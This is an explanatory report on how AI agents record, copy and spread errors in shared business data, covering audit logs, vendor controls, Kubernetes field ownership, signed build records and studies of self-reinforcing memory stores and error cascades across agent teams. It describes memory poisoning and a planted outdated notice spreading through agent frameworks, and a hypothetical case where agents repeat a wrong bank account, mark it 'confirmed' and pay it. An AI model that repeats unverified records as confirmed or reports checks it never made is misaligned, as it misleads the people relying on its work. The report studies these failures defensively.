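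Products can be inconsistent in how they record an AI agent's changes. In a ServiceNow forum thread, *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it*, a customer complained that changes made through one feature appeared under an administrator's name, while those made through another appeared as "AI". In *How to find AI agent updated history*, another customer, divyanshupa, reported that after an agent updated an employee's medical policy, the history showed an ID that matched no known user and was different each time. Changes made from the test page of one of SAP's agents appear under the name of the employee running the test, which SAP's *Changes in a case updated by CX AI Toolkit* describes as standard behaviour. These individual reports don't show how common such problems are.

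### Who may change a supplier's bank details

Companies usually protect vendor files more strictly than customer records, because a changed account number can send money to a criminal. Typically, only a few employees can edit bank details, and those employees can't release payments. A second person approves each change, and a log records the old and new values, the user and the time.

Forensic accountants interviewed in the Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* recommend confirming that a vendor is real before adding it to the file. They also advise companies to involve two people in handling money and to look for supposedly separate vendors that share a bank account. Accounting software can enforce some of these controls. SAP's lets a company mark bank details as sensitive, so that any change to them blocks payments to that vendor until a second user confirms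 the change.

This kind of control might have helped in Halden's case, but only if the second employee had asked how old the invoice was instead of just matching the number.

Requiring one person to propose a change and another to approve it makes theft harder, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and it gives a second person a chance to notice mistakes. Both benefits become doubtful when the proposer and approver are agents. The software can confirm that the proposal and the approval came from different accounts, but not that two independent reviews took place. Like the model reviewers that check records on entry, the two agents may make the same mistake, and anyone who could mislead one could probably mislead the other in the same way.

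The log may then make the control look stronger than it was. Suppose Anna's agent proposes the new account number and Ben's agent approves it, each working under its user's name. The log shows that Anna made the change and Ben approved it, although neither of them looked at it. If the agents shared one account instead, software that requires two different users would reject the approval, which would be inconvenient but would keep the log from showing a review that neither person did.

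A record and its audit log can list different people as the author of the same change. SAP describes a known issue in one of its personnel products that occurs when one user proposes a change and another approves it. The record lists the proposer as its last editor, but the audit log lists the approver as the person who made the change. An agent that reads only the record can't tell that anyone approved the change, and an auditor who reads only the log could mistake the approver for the author.

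If a company lets an agent approve changes to bank details, it should at least require the agent to save what it examined. It would be safer to leave the approval to an employee who also confirms the number with the supplier.

### Field ownership in Kubernetes

Deployment systems often record the author of each field in more detail than a CRM does. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, stores each thing it manages as an object made up of fields. A list called managedFields shows which program is responsible for which fields. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* gives an example of an object with two managers:

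| Field | Value | Manager | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "test-label" | test | kubectl | Apply | 15:00 |
| Data entry "key" | new value | kube-controller-manager | Update | 16:00 |

At 15:00, somebody applied settings to this object with kubectl, the standard command-line tool. An hour later, a background program changed the data entry and became its manager. The list shows who manages the entry now, but it isn't a history because it doesn't include the previous value.

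The type of operation matters because Kubernetes can reject an "Apply" for changing a field that another manager owns, but it never rejects an "Update" for that reason. If the background program had used "Apply", Kubernetes would have rejected the change, though the program could then have forced it through.

The manager's name also identifies only a program or workflow. Anyone who applies a change with kubectl appears as "kubectl" unless they choose another name, so ten agents and five engineers could all appear under the same name.

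Shared ownership can also look like agreement. If two programs apply the same value to a field, Kubernetes lists both as managers of that field. Suppose an agent guesses that a service is only used for testing and applies the label "environment: test". A second agent reads the object, adds another label and applies all the labels together. Kubernetes now lists both agents as managers of the "environment" label, although the second never checked the first one's guess. Anyone who later tries to apply "environment: live" will get a conflict with two managers instead of one.

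Programs do repeat values in this way. Strimzi (2026), a project for running the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, shows how a second program can add a note to an object. The program's request contains its own note and repeats the one Strimzi's software had already written.

Agents may not see any of this, because the usual command for reading an object, "kubectl get", leaves out managedFields unless the user asks for it. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes its tool for agents as "similar to running kubectl get". If the tool has the same default, agents that use it don't see who owns a field.

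The list is hidden partly because of its size. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-5958* (2026), it can take up as much as 60% of an object, and most programs never use it. The proposal would let programs request objects without the list, to save processing time and network traffic. Developers of agents have a similar reason to omit it, since a model has to process everything in its context window, and a list that takes up 60% of an object makes the text two and a half times as long.

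### When several sources describe the same server

Many companies also keep a configuration database, an inventory of their servers, applications and the connections between them. Scans, spreadsheets, cloud providers and agents may all supply data about the same server, so the company needs rules for which source takes precedence.

ServiceNow's configuration database lets a company rank sources for particular fields. The company might rank an automated scan above a spreadsheet for a server's operating system, since the scan examines the machine itself. It might rank a staff directory first for the server's owner, which a scan can't detect. A lower-ranked source can overwrite a higher-ranked source's value only if the company has set a time limit and the higher-ranked source hasn't refreshed the value within that limit. The database can also store the date a scan last found the server, which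 is closer to a "last checked" date than anything in the standard CRM fields.

Deciding where agents belong in such a ranking is hard. If an agent ranks high, its guesses can replace good data. If it ranks low, the database may reject a correction that the agent took from reliable new evidence. Any single rank also treats all the agent's values as equally reliable, when one may come from a signed contract and another from a salesman's remark. Ranking each value by the evidence behind it would be better, but the database can do that only if the agent supplies the evidence.

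Many companies haven't settled who is responsible for their data. Ramzipoor cites a ServiceNow survey of 4,500 executives in which 71% of the companies most advanced in using AI had formal policies on data ownership and control, compared with 22% of the others.

### Signed build records

Software builds, which turn source code into runnable programs, often have the best provenance of any records discussed here. In-toto provides a standard format for signed statements about builds, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what those statements should contain and how well the build system should protect them.

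A build record contains a digital fingerprint of the finished program, the identity of the system that built it, and the instructions and source code that the system used. An agent can check it in three steps:

1. Calculate the program's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the record.
2. Check that the signature on the record belongs to the build system.
3. Compare the builder and the source code with those that the company expects.

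SLSA's first build level requires only that a build record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record. The third also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the build's own steps, so that a compromised build can't forge the record.

If everything matches, the agent has good evidence of how the program was built, but it doesn't know whether the program is safe or whether it runs on a test server or a live one. As with MemLineage's signed memory entries, a valid signature doesn't make a statement true. If an agent wrongly reports that a program passed its security tests, a trusted system can still sign the report. Otsuka and colleagues similarly point out that credentials identifying running programs can prove that a trusted process is present, but not what it will do next.

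### Logs of actions and evidence for values

Most of the systems described so far keep some kind of action log. A good log entry shows, for example, that an agent changed Halden's account number to 4471 at 10:32 on a certain day. Checking the number itself requires other evidence, such as the invoice that contained it or a note of a phone call to Halden, because the log could be complete and accurate even if the agent had invented the number.

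More logging doesn't necessarily show whether a change was approved. Atlassian, which makes project management software, records the tool, the action and the user in its audit log whenever an agent uses a tool through its MCP service. This would help an administrator find out which agent changed a project's deadline, but not whether anyone had agreed to the new date.

The table shows what each kind of record typically offers.

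| | Customer record | Vendor's bank details | Deployment metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | User or source label, if the history covers the field | Editor, and the approver if the company requires one | Program responsible for each field; signed builder identity for builds |
| Evidence | No standard place for it | Documents attached to the change, if the company requires them | None for ordinary labels; source code and instructions for builds |
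| Last check | Not recorded, only the last change | Date of approval, which may not have included a check | Date of the last scan in some configuration databases |
| Visible to the reading agent | Usually only if it asks | Depends on the tool; the log is usually separate | Hidden by default in Kubernetes; build records need a separate check |

A company could fill most of these gaps by adding three fields next to each important value: a link to the evidence, the date of the last check and the name of whoever did it. The tool that agents use to read the value would also have to return these fields. Like the more demanding checks on entry, this would make sense only where a mistake could do serious harm, such as in the label that separates a test system from a live one.

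### What the rules and guidance require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must normally keep them for at least six months. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these requirements would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

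Most agents that update vendor files, CRMs or deployment labels probably fall outside these duties, because such work isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even where the duties apply, they concern the system's operation and don't require evidence for every value it writes. A value can also stay in a database for years after the company deletes the log of how it got there. Otsuka and colleagues add that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its delegated authority.

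The most relevant security guidance is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, released in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. One item, "Memory & Context Poisoning", covers false or malicious information that enters an agent's memory and affects its later decisions. OWASP recommends checking what enters memory, recording where it came from and letting unverified entries expire. It also warns against automatically saving an agent's own output as trusted memory. Many of the errors in Halden's file became established that way.

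Another item, "Cascading Failures", covers a single fault that spreads through connected agents. OWASP's advice includes limits on how much damage one agent can do, independent checks before important actions, and tamper-evident logs that link each action to the agents and steps behind it.

The list is voluntary, and Otsuka and colleagues note that it doesn't provide a protocol for identifying agents or access controls that a company could use directly. A company that wants to follow it still has to decide which fields need evidence, where to store it and which agents can see it.

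## Does a store that agents write to correct itself?

OWASP's advice against automatically saving an agent's output as trusted memory would matter less if errors in a store became rare without anyone correcting them. They might, because new correct entries dilute the false ones. Suppose one of ten notes about Halden Packaging gives the wrong bank account. If agents add 90 correct notes, the false share falls from 10% to 1%, even though nobody has found the mistake. An agent that retrieves a few notes at random will then rarely see the wrong one.

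This assumes that the new notes are correct. Agents usually read a store before they write to it, so an agent that retrieves a wrong note may repeat it. The store then holds two wrong notes, which makes the next agent more likely to retrieve one and repeat it. If this repetition continues, even the few errors that pass an admission check may eventually outnumber the true records.

### One agent, ten records and 150 answers

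Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested both expectations by letting an agent answer the same question again and again from a store that it also wrote to. The store was append-only, which means that records could enter it but nothing could change or remove them. Each run worked like this:

1. The store starts with ten records about an invented fact, such as the quarterly revenue of a company called Palgrove Dynamics. The true figure is 28.35 million. Either one or nine of the ten records give a false figure that differs by one digit, such as 28.36 million.
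2. A program picks eight records at random and shows them to the agent.
3. The agent answers a plain question about the revenue. The prompt doesn't warn it that some records may be wrong.
4. The program adds the answer to the store as a new record and returns to step 2.

After 150 answers, the store holds 160 records. The main tests used five fairly small open models. The facts were invented so that no model could know them from its training. The agent itself wrote every false record after the first ten, with no attacker involved.

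Chen and colleagues describe each model by its copy function, the chance that it gives a false answer when a given number of the eight records are false. They measured it by counting answers during the runs. The table covers three of the models, in runs that began with nine false records.

| False records among the eight | Gemma 3 27B | Phi-4 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 21% | 54% |
| 5 | 4% | 31% | 68% |
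| 6 | 10% | 52% | 88% |
| 7 | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The low figures in the upper rows may make the models look better than they are. Gemma had no information about which of two invented numbers was right, yet it gave the true one 97% of the time when it retrieved four true records and four false ones. In these runs, an agent could retrieve four true records only after it had added at least three true answers. The figures for even splits therefore come from runs that were already recovering, perhaps because the model happened to be more likely to give the true number on that topic.

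The copy function determines which way the false share tends to move. If f is the false share, n is the number of records and g is the chance that the next answer is false, averaged over the samples the agent might retrieve, then each answer changes the false share by about

(g − f) / n

Suppose an agent adds its answers to a store of 100 records, 60 of which are false. If 70% of its answers are false, each answer raises the false share by about 0.1 percentage points on average. If 50% are false, each answer lowers it by the same amount. The false share therefore shrinks toward zero as long as the agent's answers are false less often than the stored records are, and grows as long as they are false more often. Each answer changes the share less as the store grows.

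The share of false records can't reach 100%, because the store keeps its original true records. If nine of the first ten records are false, the worst possible result after 150 answers is 159 false records out of 160, or 99.4%.

### Most runs end near one extreme

Chen and colleagues ran this test 220 times, using 44 topics with each of the five models and starting each run from a store with nine false records. In 173 runs, more than half of the records were false at the end, usually nearly all of them. In 39 runs, the share of false records fell below about 31%, and only 8 runs ended in between.

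The final false share averaged 79%, but only 18 of the 220 runs ended within ten points of that average. A company that tracked the average error rate across many topics could easily conclude that each topic was somewhat unreliable, when most were almost entirely wrong and the rest were mostly right.

Two of Gemma's runs ended very differently, although in both, seven of the first eight records the agent read were false. In one run, it answered with the true figure anyway, did so in 148 of its 150 answers, and finished with a false share of 7%. In the other, it repeated the false figure, did so 146 times in all, and finished with a false share of 99.4%.

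The early answers seem to matter most. In an initial set of 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen by the second step correctly predicted the ending in 12. Waiting until step 30 gave no better prediction. Chen and colleagues regard this timing as unexplained, but their measurements for Gemma suggest part of the answer. If its first answer is false, the store has ten false records and one true one, and the next answer has about a 95% chance of being false. If the first answer is true, the store has nine false records and two true ones. The agent then retrieves both true records 51% of the time, one of them 44% of the time and neither 5% of the time, so the chance of a false answer is

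0.51 × 0.10 + 0.44 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 1.00 ≈ 0.51

A single true answer nearly halves the chance that the next one is false.

The topic also accounted for 58% of the variation in how the 220 runs ended, while the choice of model accounted for only 6%. Models are apparently more likely to repeat some invented numbers than others, and a true first answer may partly reflect an easy topic.

Starting with mostly true records was less of a protection than the argument from dilution suggests. Chen and colleagues tested Gemma with different starting stores:

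| False share at the start | Runs | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 50% |
| 30% | 20 | 70% |
| 50% | 20 | 75% |
| 90% | 44 | 68% |

Larger models did no better. Starting from nine false records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. Together, that is 85% of runs, where Chen and colleagues had predicted fewer than half. Neither model is current, and two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives no reason to expect that a company can solve the problem by buying a larger model.

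### Facts that the model already knows

The results were much better for real facts. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 36 capitals from the public database Wikidata, using another real capital as the false answer. When nine of the ten starting records were false, about 17% of 360 runs ended with mostly false records. The same two models had ended that way in 76% of their runs on invented figures.

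The models' own knowledge probably explains most of the difference, because it gave them a source of true answers outside the store. But when all eight records gave the wrong capital, the models still repeated it 41% of the time for the third of cases they knew best and 71% of the time for the third they knew least. For invented figures, they repeated the wrong answer 100% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also used the real facts to test a simple rule about rare errors. If a small share f of the records is false, an agent that reads eight of them will see a false one about 8f of the time. If it copies that record with probability c, the chance of a false answer is about 8f × c. An error should therefore spread if the agent copies a lone false record more than one time in eight, because 8f × c is then greater than f.

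The rule correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs that started with one false record. But always predicting a fall could have been right in as many as 341 of those runs, because only about 19 ended mostly false.

For a company's records, the invented figures are probably the better guide. A model may have learned the capital of Australia in training, but not Halden's bank account, the payment terms for the Leiden plant or which server is live. If the store has these wrong, the model can't correct them from its training.

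### The same true records help more if they come early

Chen and colleagues then tried four ways of keeping the store accurate. The most useful was replacing 15 of the agent's 150 answers with the true figures, as if somebody had looked them up. They did this at the start of the run, at even intervals or at the end, and compared the results with runs that had no replacements. All the runs began with nine false records.

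| When the 15 true records arrived | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| First 15 steps | 20% |
| Evenly spaced | 33% |
| Last 15 steps | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

The three groups that received help had the same number of true records added from outside, so only the timing differed. Part of the reason timing matters is arithmetic. Adding 15 true records to a store of ten records, nine of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 36% (9/25). The agent's next answers then have a good chance of being true. If the same 15 records are added after the agent has stored 135 false answers, they lower the false share only from 99% (144/145) to 90% (144/160), and there are no later answers for them to influence.

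Tripling the number of true records didn't make up for putting them at the end. With 45 true records at the start, 7% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 47% when all 45 came at the end, the same share as with no true records.

Each percentage comes from only 15 runs on three unusually easy topics. Without help, 47% of runs on those topics ended mostly false, compared with 79% of runs on 44 topics. The ranking of the schedules is more reliable than the percentages, because it held when Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 220 runs for each schedule and 45, 75 or 120 true records. Early records did best and late ones worst every time.

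This is good evidence for checking records when agents write them, or soon afterwards. It doesn't count against re-checking before an important action, because an agent that phones Halden before paying will use the right account even if every note in the store is wrong. But the phone call may do little for the next agent. If the store has a hundred notes with the old account number and the agent adds one with the new number, later agents will still mostly read the old one. To help them, the agent has to replace the old notes or mark them outdated, as StateWise does when it saves a correction.

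### A check that follows the majority

A second approach accepted an answer into the store only if it agreed with most of the eight records the agent had just read. In all five models, this check worked when the store was mostly right and made matters worse when the store was mostly wrong.

The check makes the initial majority permanent, whether that majority is true or false. If nine of ten records are false, any eight of them include at least seven false ones, so the check rejects every true answer and accepts the false one. It does the reverse if nine of ten are true.

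The check also removed whatever ability the models had to recover. In a test on seven further topics, three models ended with average false shares of 73%, 75% and 93% without the check, but all three ended at 99.4% with it.

This result applies to a very simple check, not to admission checks in general, although ConsistencyGate runs a similar risk if it looks for evidence in the same store. The source of the evidence matters for a company. It can test whether a supplier's new bank account number is correct by comparing it with a signed letter from the supplier. Checking the number against the company's existing notes mainly tests whether it is new, which is why Halden's correct number failed.

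### The agent's last answer and labels of origin

In the third approach, the agent read eight items, with one place reserved for its previous answer. Chen and colleagues thought this might help by giving the agent a steady record of its current conclusion, or hurt by making it repeat itself.

Neither effect was consistent. With one false record at the start, the reserved place helped or made no difference in four of the five models, but the result was weaker on one of the three topics. With nine false records, four models showed no clear change and one did worse. An agent's last answer contains no new evidence, so there was little reason to expect it to correct anything. The reserved place might work better if the current value came from an outside check, but Chen and colleagues haven't tested that.

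In the fourth approach, Chen and colleagues labelled each record with its source, expecting the agent to discount records it had written itself. In stores where most records were false at the start, the labels lowered the final share of false records for only two of five models. One model's rate of repeating false records fell from 80% to 22% with labels, while another's rose from 31% to 58%.

The labels failed because they didn't indicate which records were true. The agent's own answers were right about as often as the records it had read, so knowing that the agent wrote a record was no reason to trust it more or less. In a further test, the experimenters varied how accurate the labels were. All five models did best with accurate labels, worse with scrambled ones and worst with misleading ones. Results with partly accurate labels didn't fall neatly in between, so performance didn't simply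 rise with label accuracy.

Scrambled labels weren't harmless either. With them, the false share averaged 86%, closer to the result with misleading labels than with accurate ones. A useless label still takes up space in the context window, and the agent may act on it.

Despite this result, a company can still use a record's origin to decide whether to trust it, but only if origin predicts accuracy, as it did in the earlier example of typed and inferred vendor records. The company should measure the error rate for each origin before it relies on the labels.

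### When every search returns the same records

All the results so far depend on the program picking records at random. Most real systems instead rank records by how closely their wording matches the question, and ranking them this way greatly changed the results.

| False share at the start | Mostly false at the end, random choice | Mostly false at the end, ranked by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 3% |
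| 90% | 93% | 100% |

Ranking made a mostly true store safer, but it also made a mostly false store unlikely to correct itself. The question was always the same, so the search kept returning the same records. In one check, it returned the same eight records on 59 consecutive steps, which random choice never did. The agent kept adding answers but hardly ever read them, so early errors were unlikely to multiply and late corrections were unlikely to be seen.

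A better search method wouldn't easily fix this. The question "What is the revenue of Palgrove Dynamics?" matches a record that lists 28.35 million just as well as one that lists 28.36 million, because the question doesn't contain the figure. Chen and colleagues compared three ranking methods, and none could usefully separate true records from false ones. Two of them scored every record on the topic equally and returned the eight oldest, so an agent relying on them would never see a correction added after those eight.

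This test covered only ten topics and a few models, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a company can easily check whether its own search returns the newest record about a supplier or the one whose wording best matches the query.

An advantage of random choice is that repeated reads can reveal a disagreement. Chen and colleagues built stores in which 90% of the records were false and asked four models each question eight times, with a new random sample each time. A single answer was right only 13% to 23% of the time, but at least one of the eight was right for 63% to 75% of the questions. The true figure was still in the store, and the conflicting answers could have prompted someone to look it up.

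As the share of false records grows, a search is less likely to return a true one that could warn the reader. If only one of 160 records is true, a random sample of eight has a 5% chance of including it. If the search returns the same eight records every time, repeating it provides no new information.

### Stores that replace old records

An append-only store resembles the notes, ticket comments and monthly digests that accumulate in a company's systems. In a bank account field, by contrast, a new value replaces the old one. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a memory that also replaces old entries. The agent keeps at most four past attempts at each task: its most efficient success, its first success after a failure, the failure that has since proved most useful, and its latest failure. A new attempt can replace one of these.

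The false share of such a store should settle at a level that doesn't depend on where it started. Suppose that each update has a chance c of replacing a correct record with a false one and a chance r of replacing a false record with a correct one. In the long run, the two kinds of change balance, so if e is the false share,

(1 − e) × c = e × r

which gives

e = c / (c + r)

If the contamination rate c is 2% and the correction rate r is 8%, a fifth of the records will be false in the long run, whether 10% or 90% were false at the start. Yang and colleagues present this as an upper limit when c is the highest possible contamination rate and r is the lowest possible correction rate. They didn't measure either rate, because they would have had to rerun tasks with and without each record.

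The formula assumes that both rates stay constant. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the chance of a false answer rose as false records accumulated. If agents fill in fields by copying from other fields, c could rise in the same way, and a store with replaceable records might also end up near one extreme.

Agents also need evidence that a record is wrong before they can correct it. An agent that attempts a task learns whether it succeeded, which gives it grounds to replace a bad record. The agents updating Halden's profile got no such feedback. As long as they used only the company's own files, r was close to zero, and at r = 0 the formula gives a false share of 100%.

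Yang and colleagues tested how fast their memory lost bad records. They made 10% of the records irrelevant or misleading in the first round and let the agent practise for ten rounds. At the end, bad records made up 0.15% of their memory with four slots per task, compared with 1.02% for MemRL, an existing system that keeps adding records.

The second figure is close to what dilution alone would produce. If each round adds about as many records as the first and all the new ones are correct, the share of false records falls from 10% to 1% over ten rounds. So the optimistic expectation can be right when new records come from tasks with a visible result rather than from the store itself.

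Feedback from results has its own weakness, which Yang and colleagues call the memory-reward trap. When a task succeeds, their agent gives some credit to every record it retrieved, because it can't identify which ones helped. A useless or false record can therefore gain a good rating by being retrieved alongside good ones. When the researchers made MemRL try neglected records more often, the average number of times a bad record received credit this way rose from 3.7 to 7.2. A wrong delivery address in a supplier's profile could look reliable after a dozen successful payments that never used it.

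Replacing a value can also erase a correct one. If an employee had entered 9026 in Halden's profile, an agent could have overwritten it with the wrong number from the old invoice. An append-only store would have kept both numbers. A company can get most of the benefit of each design by keeping old values in a history and giving agents only the current one, provided that somebody outside the loop can correct the current value.

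### Errors that return as new rules

Deleting a false record may not be enough if agents have already acted on it. Suppose an agent stores the rule "invoices with new bank details are fraudulent", and later agents reject every such invoice. An employee notices the mistake and deletes the rule. The log still shows many rejected invoices with new bank details, so an agent that studies the log for lessons may well write the same rule again.

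Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They compared several kinds of memory on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments, using three models. The agents practised for ten rounds of 50 tasks, saving what they learned. After each round, the researchers tested them on separate tasks without letting the memory change. The table gives the average success rate after the last round.

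| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Records of past attempts, plus rules and summaries | 49.3% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Records of past attempts, with temporary rules | 59.9% |

Stored rules were better than no memory on average, but adding them to the records of past attempts lowered the success rate by about four points.

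The best method was a remedy that Wang and colleagues call Anti-Persistence. The agent permanently stores only what it did and whether it succeeded. For each new task, it retrieves similar attempts and either reads them directly or uses them to write temporary guidance, such as a plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. It chooses based on what worked on similar tasks, and deletes any guidance after the task. An agent that misreads the records therefore doesn't save its misreading as a rule for later tasks.

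To test the deletion step, Wang and colleagues also ran a version that stored the guidance for later use. Deleting the guidance gave better results in all four comparisons. On household tasks, the gain was 28 points for Llama 4 Scout but only 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which already succeeded over 90% of the time.

The evidence that errors lead to new errors is weaker than the evidence that the remedy works. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents that retrieved it succeeded noticeably less often than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings, new rules drawn from attempts that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But some rules may have been flagged because agents used them on harder tasks, and the new rules drawn from those attempts would then come from harder tasks too.

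A small experiment used the same 30 tasks to test the effect of rule quality separately from task difficulty. An agent succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with wrong ones. With so few tasks, the difference between wrong rules and no rules is only about one task, so lacking the right rule reduced success more than having a wrong one.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 check each new rule before the agent stored it. On shopping tasks, this raised the rules-only memory's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even rules that pass a check may suit a new task less well than guidance written for it.

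For trust by origin, these results favour keeping the original record over keeping a labelled conclusion. TierMem likewise gained most of its accuracy from having the original text. This remedy is incomplete, because bad guidance can still influence an attempt, and the record of that attempt stays in the store. It also relies on each record ending with a reliable statement of whether the task succeeded, which the simulations provided but many business records lack. A payment log would show that €18,400 had left the company's account, but not that Halden was still waiting for it.

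## How a false entry spreads between agents

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a single agent mostly reread its own answers. In a company, agents also read each other's work, and an entry can look as if several agents have checked it when they have only repeated it. The agent that paid Halden Packaging's old account made this mistake when it took the monthly digest as support for the vendor profile.

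*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how much repetition alone can sway a model. The models read fictional news reports containing false claims about fictional people, so they had no other information about those people. The table gives the share of false claims that three of the models accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
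|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| The same, with a note that all three reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 0% |

Copies under different names influenced the two smaller models much more than copies under one name, but both models accepted fewer claims once they saw five or ten copies. Only Gemini consistently used the note about the common source, so a database that recorded the link between Halden's profile and the digest would help some readers more than others.

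### The rule for passing on a claim

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of spread, which it calls an error cascade, with mathematics similar to that used for epidemics. The model follows one false claim through a group of agents that work in rounds. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion depends on it. Halden's digest depended on the claim in this way. It never gave the account number, but "bank details confirmed" was wrong if the number was wrong. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it hasn't adopted it. The group has reached a false consensus when the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

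The model has two rates. The transmission rate, β, is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, whether it forgets the claim, notices the mistake or checks an outside source. If sᵢ is the chance that agent i holds the claim now, its chance in the next round is

(1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × sⱼ)]

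The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the terms for every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first part of the formula covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that doesn't hold the claim and picks it up from at least one of the agents it reads.

If β is 0.37, an agent that reads from one colleague who holds the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it. With two such colleagues, the chance is 1 − 0.63² ≈ 60%. The formula treats them as two separate chances to adopt the claim even if one colleague copied it from the other, so in this model repetition alone makes adoption more likely.

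While few agents hold the claim, their expected number changes each round by a factor of roughly 1 − δ + βρ. Here ρ is the network's spectral radius, the factor by which the number of routes from agent to agent eventually grows each time the routes get one link longer. The claim therefore tends to spread at first if

βρ > δ

### Six agents in a group, and agents in a chain

If six agents all read each other's output, each agent's output reaches five others, so the spectral radius is 5. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.370 and δ at 0.025 for groups of five agents connected this way, so applying their figures to six is an extrapolation.

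With these values, βρ is 1.85, far above 0.025. If one agent starts with a false claim, the full formula gives an expected 2.8 agents holding it after one round, 4.8 after two and 5.7 after three. Growth slows only because few agents are left to adopt the claim.

Better recovery alone couldn't prevent the early growth in this group. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round (δ = 1), each would already have passed it to 1.85 others on average. The company would have to make agents less likely to repeat what they read, or have them read fewer of each other's outputs.

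In a strictly one-way chain, each agent reads only the agent before it. Every route stops at the last agent, so no route can keep getting longer and the spectral radius is zero. The condition for growth can never hold. Even so, if each agent has one chance to pass the claim on, it reaches the end of k links with probability

βᵏ

Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.920 for chains, which gives a false claim a 72% chance of getting through four links and a 43% chance of getting through ten. If the agents work for several rounds, the claim has more chances to pass each link.

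The condition therefore measures whether a claim multiplies as it circulates, but a company can't use it to rule out a claim reaching a particular agent. Halden's four agents read only earlier agents' work, so their network also had a spectral radius of zero. The wrong account number still reached the agent that made the payment.

### Estimates for four network shapes

Xie and colleagues estimated the two rates by running groups of five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each network shape. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted another agent as having adopted it once that agent's output contained the exact codeword. The network shapes determine the spectral radii below.

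| Network shape | Spectral radius | β | δ | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent linked to four others | 2 | 0.670 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.920 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some two-way links | 0 to 1.7 | 0.850 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| All agents read each other | 4 | 0.370 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The group in which every agent read every other agent had by far the lowest transmission rate, but the codeword still reached nearly every agent in it. Each agent saw the codeword from several colleagues at once, which made up for the lower chance of picking it up from any one of them.

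The model's curves matched the observed spread closely, but a close match is easy to get with two adjustable rates and only four later rounds to fit. A codeword is also an odd stand-in for a false claim, because an agent has no reason to doubt it and nothing to check it against. The near-zero recovery rates may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent would treat a suspicious bank account number.

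### Three weaknesses in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then tested a more realistic error in six software frameworks for organising agents, using teams of three or four. They gave one agent, usually the first, instructions containing a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved.

The first weakness was that one error could spread to the whole team. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted it by the end of every run, and in the sixth, an average of 89% had. Some of these teams included a reviewer, but that didn't reliably stop the spread. The error had a strong start because it was placed in the instructions, which models are trained to follow. The test shows how far an error can spread from there, but not how often ordinary work produces one.

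How far an error spread also depended on where it began. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that started with the coordinator reached 100% of agents. One that started with an ordinary worker reached 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other, because it had to get past the coordinator first. A company with limited time would do well to check first the agents, and probably the records, that most other agents read.

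The third weakness is that the later a correction comes, the more work has already been built on the error. Xie and colleagues call this consensus inertia. On average, corrections at the second step came after one round of affected work, and corrections at the sixth step came after 3.9 rounds. But this measure counts the work done before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if agents accepted every correction immediately. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) provides better evidence that errors persist, because it found that honest agents sometimes kept relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left.

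### Tracing each claim to its origin

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues built a program that sits between the agents and inspects every message before delivery.

1. It splits the message into single claims and records each claim's source, time and links to other claims.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones can pass. If a claim contradicts one, the program returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence.
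3. The remaining claims are uncertain. In the cheapest mode, the program passes them on with a warning label. In the middle mode, it verifies those from central agents against outside evidence, and in the strictest mode it verifies them all.
4. If the sender repeats a contradicted claim too many times, the program removes it from the message.

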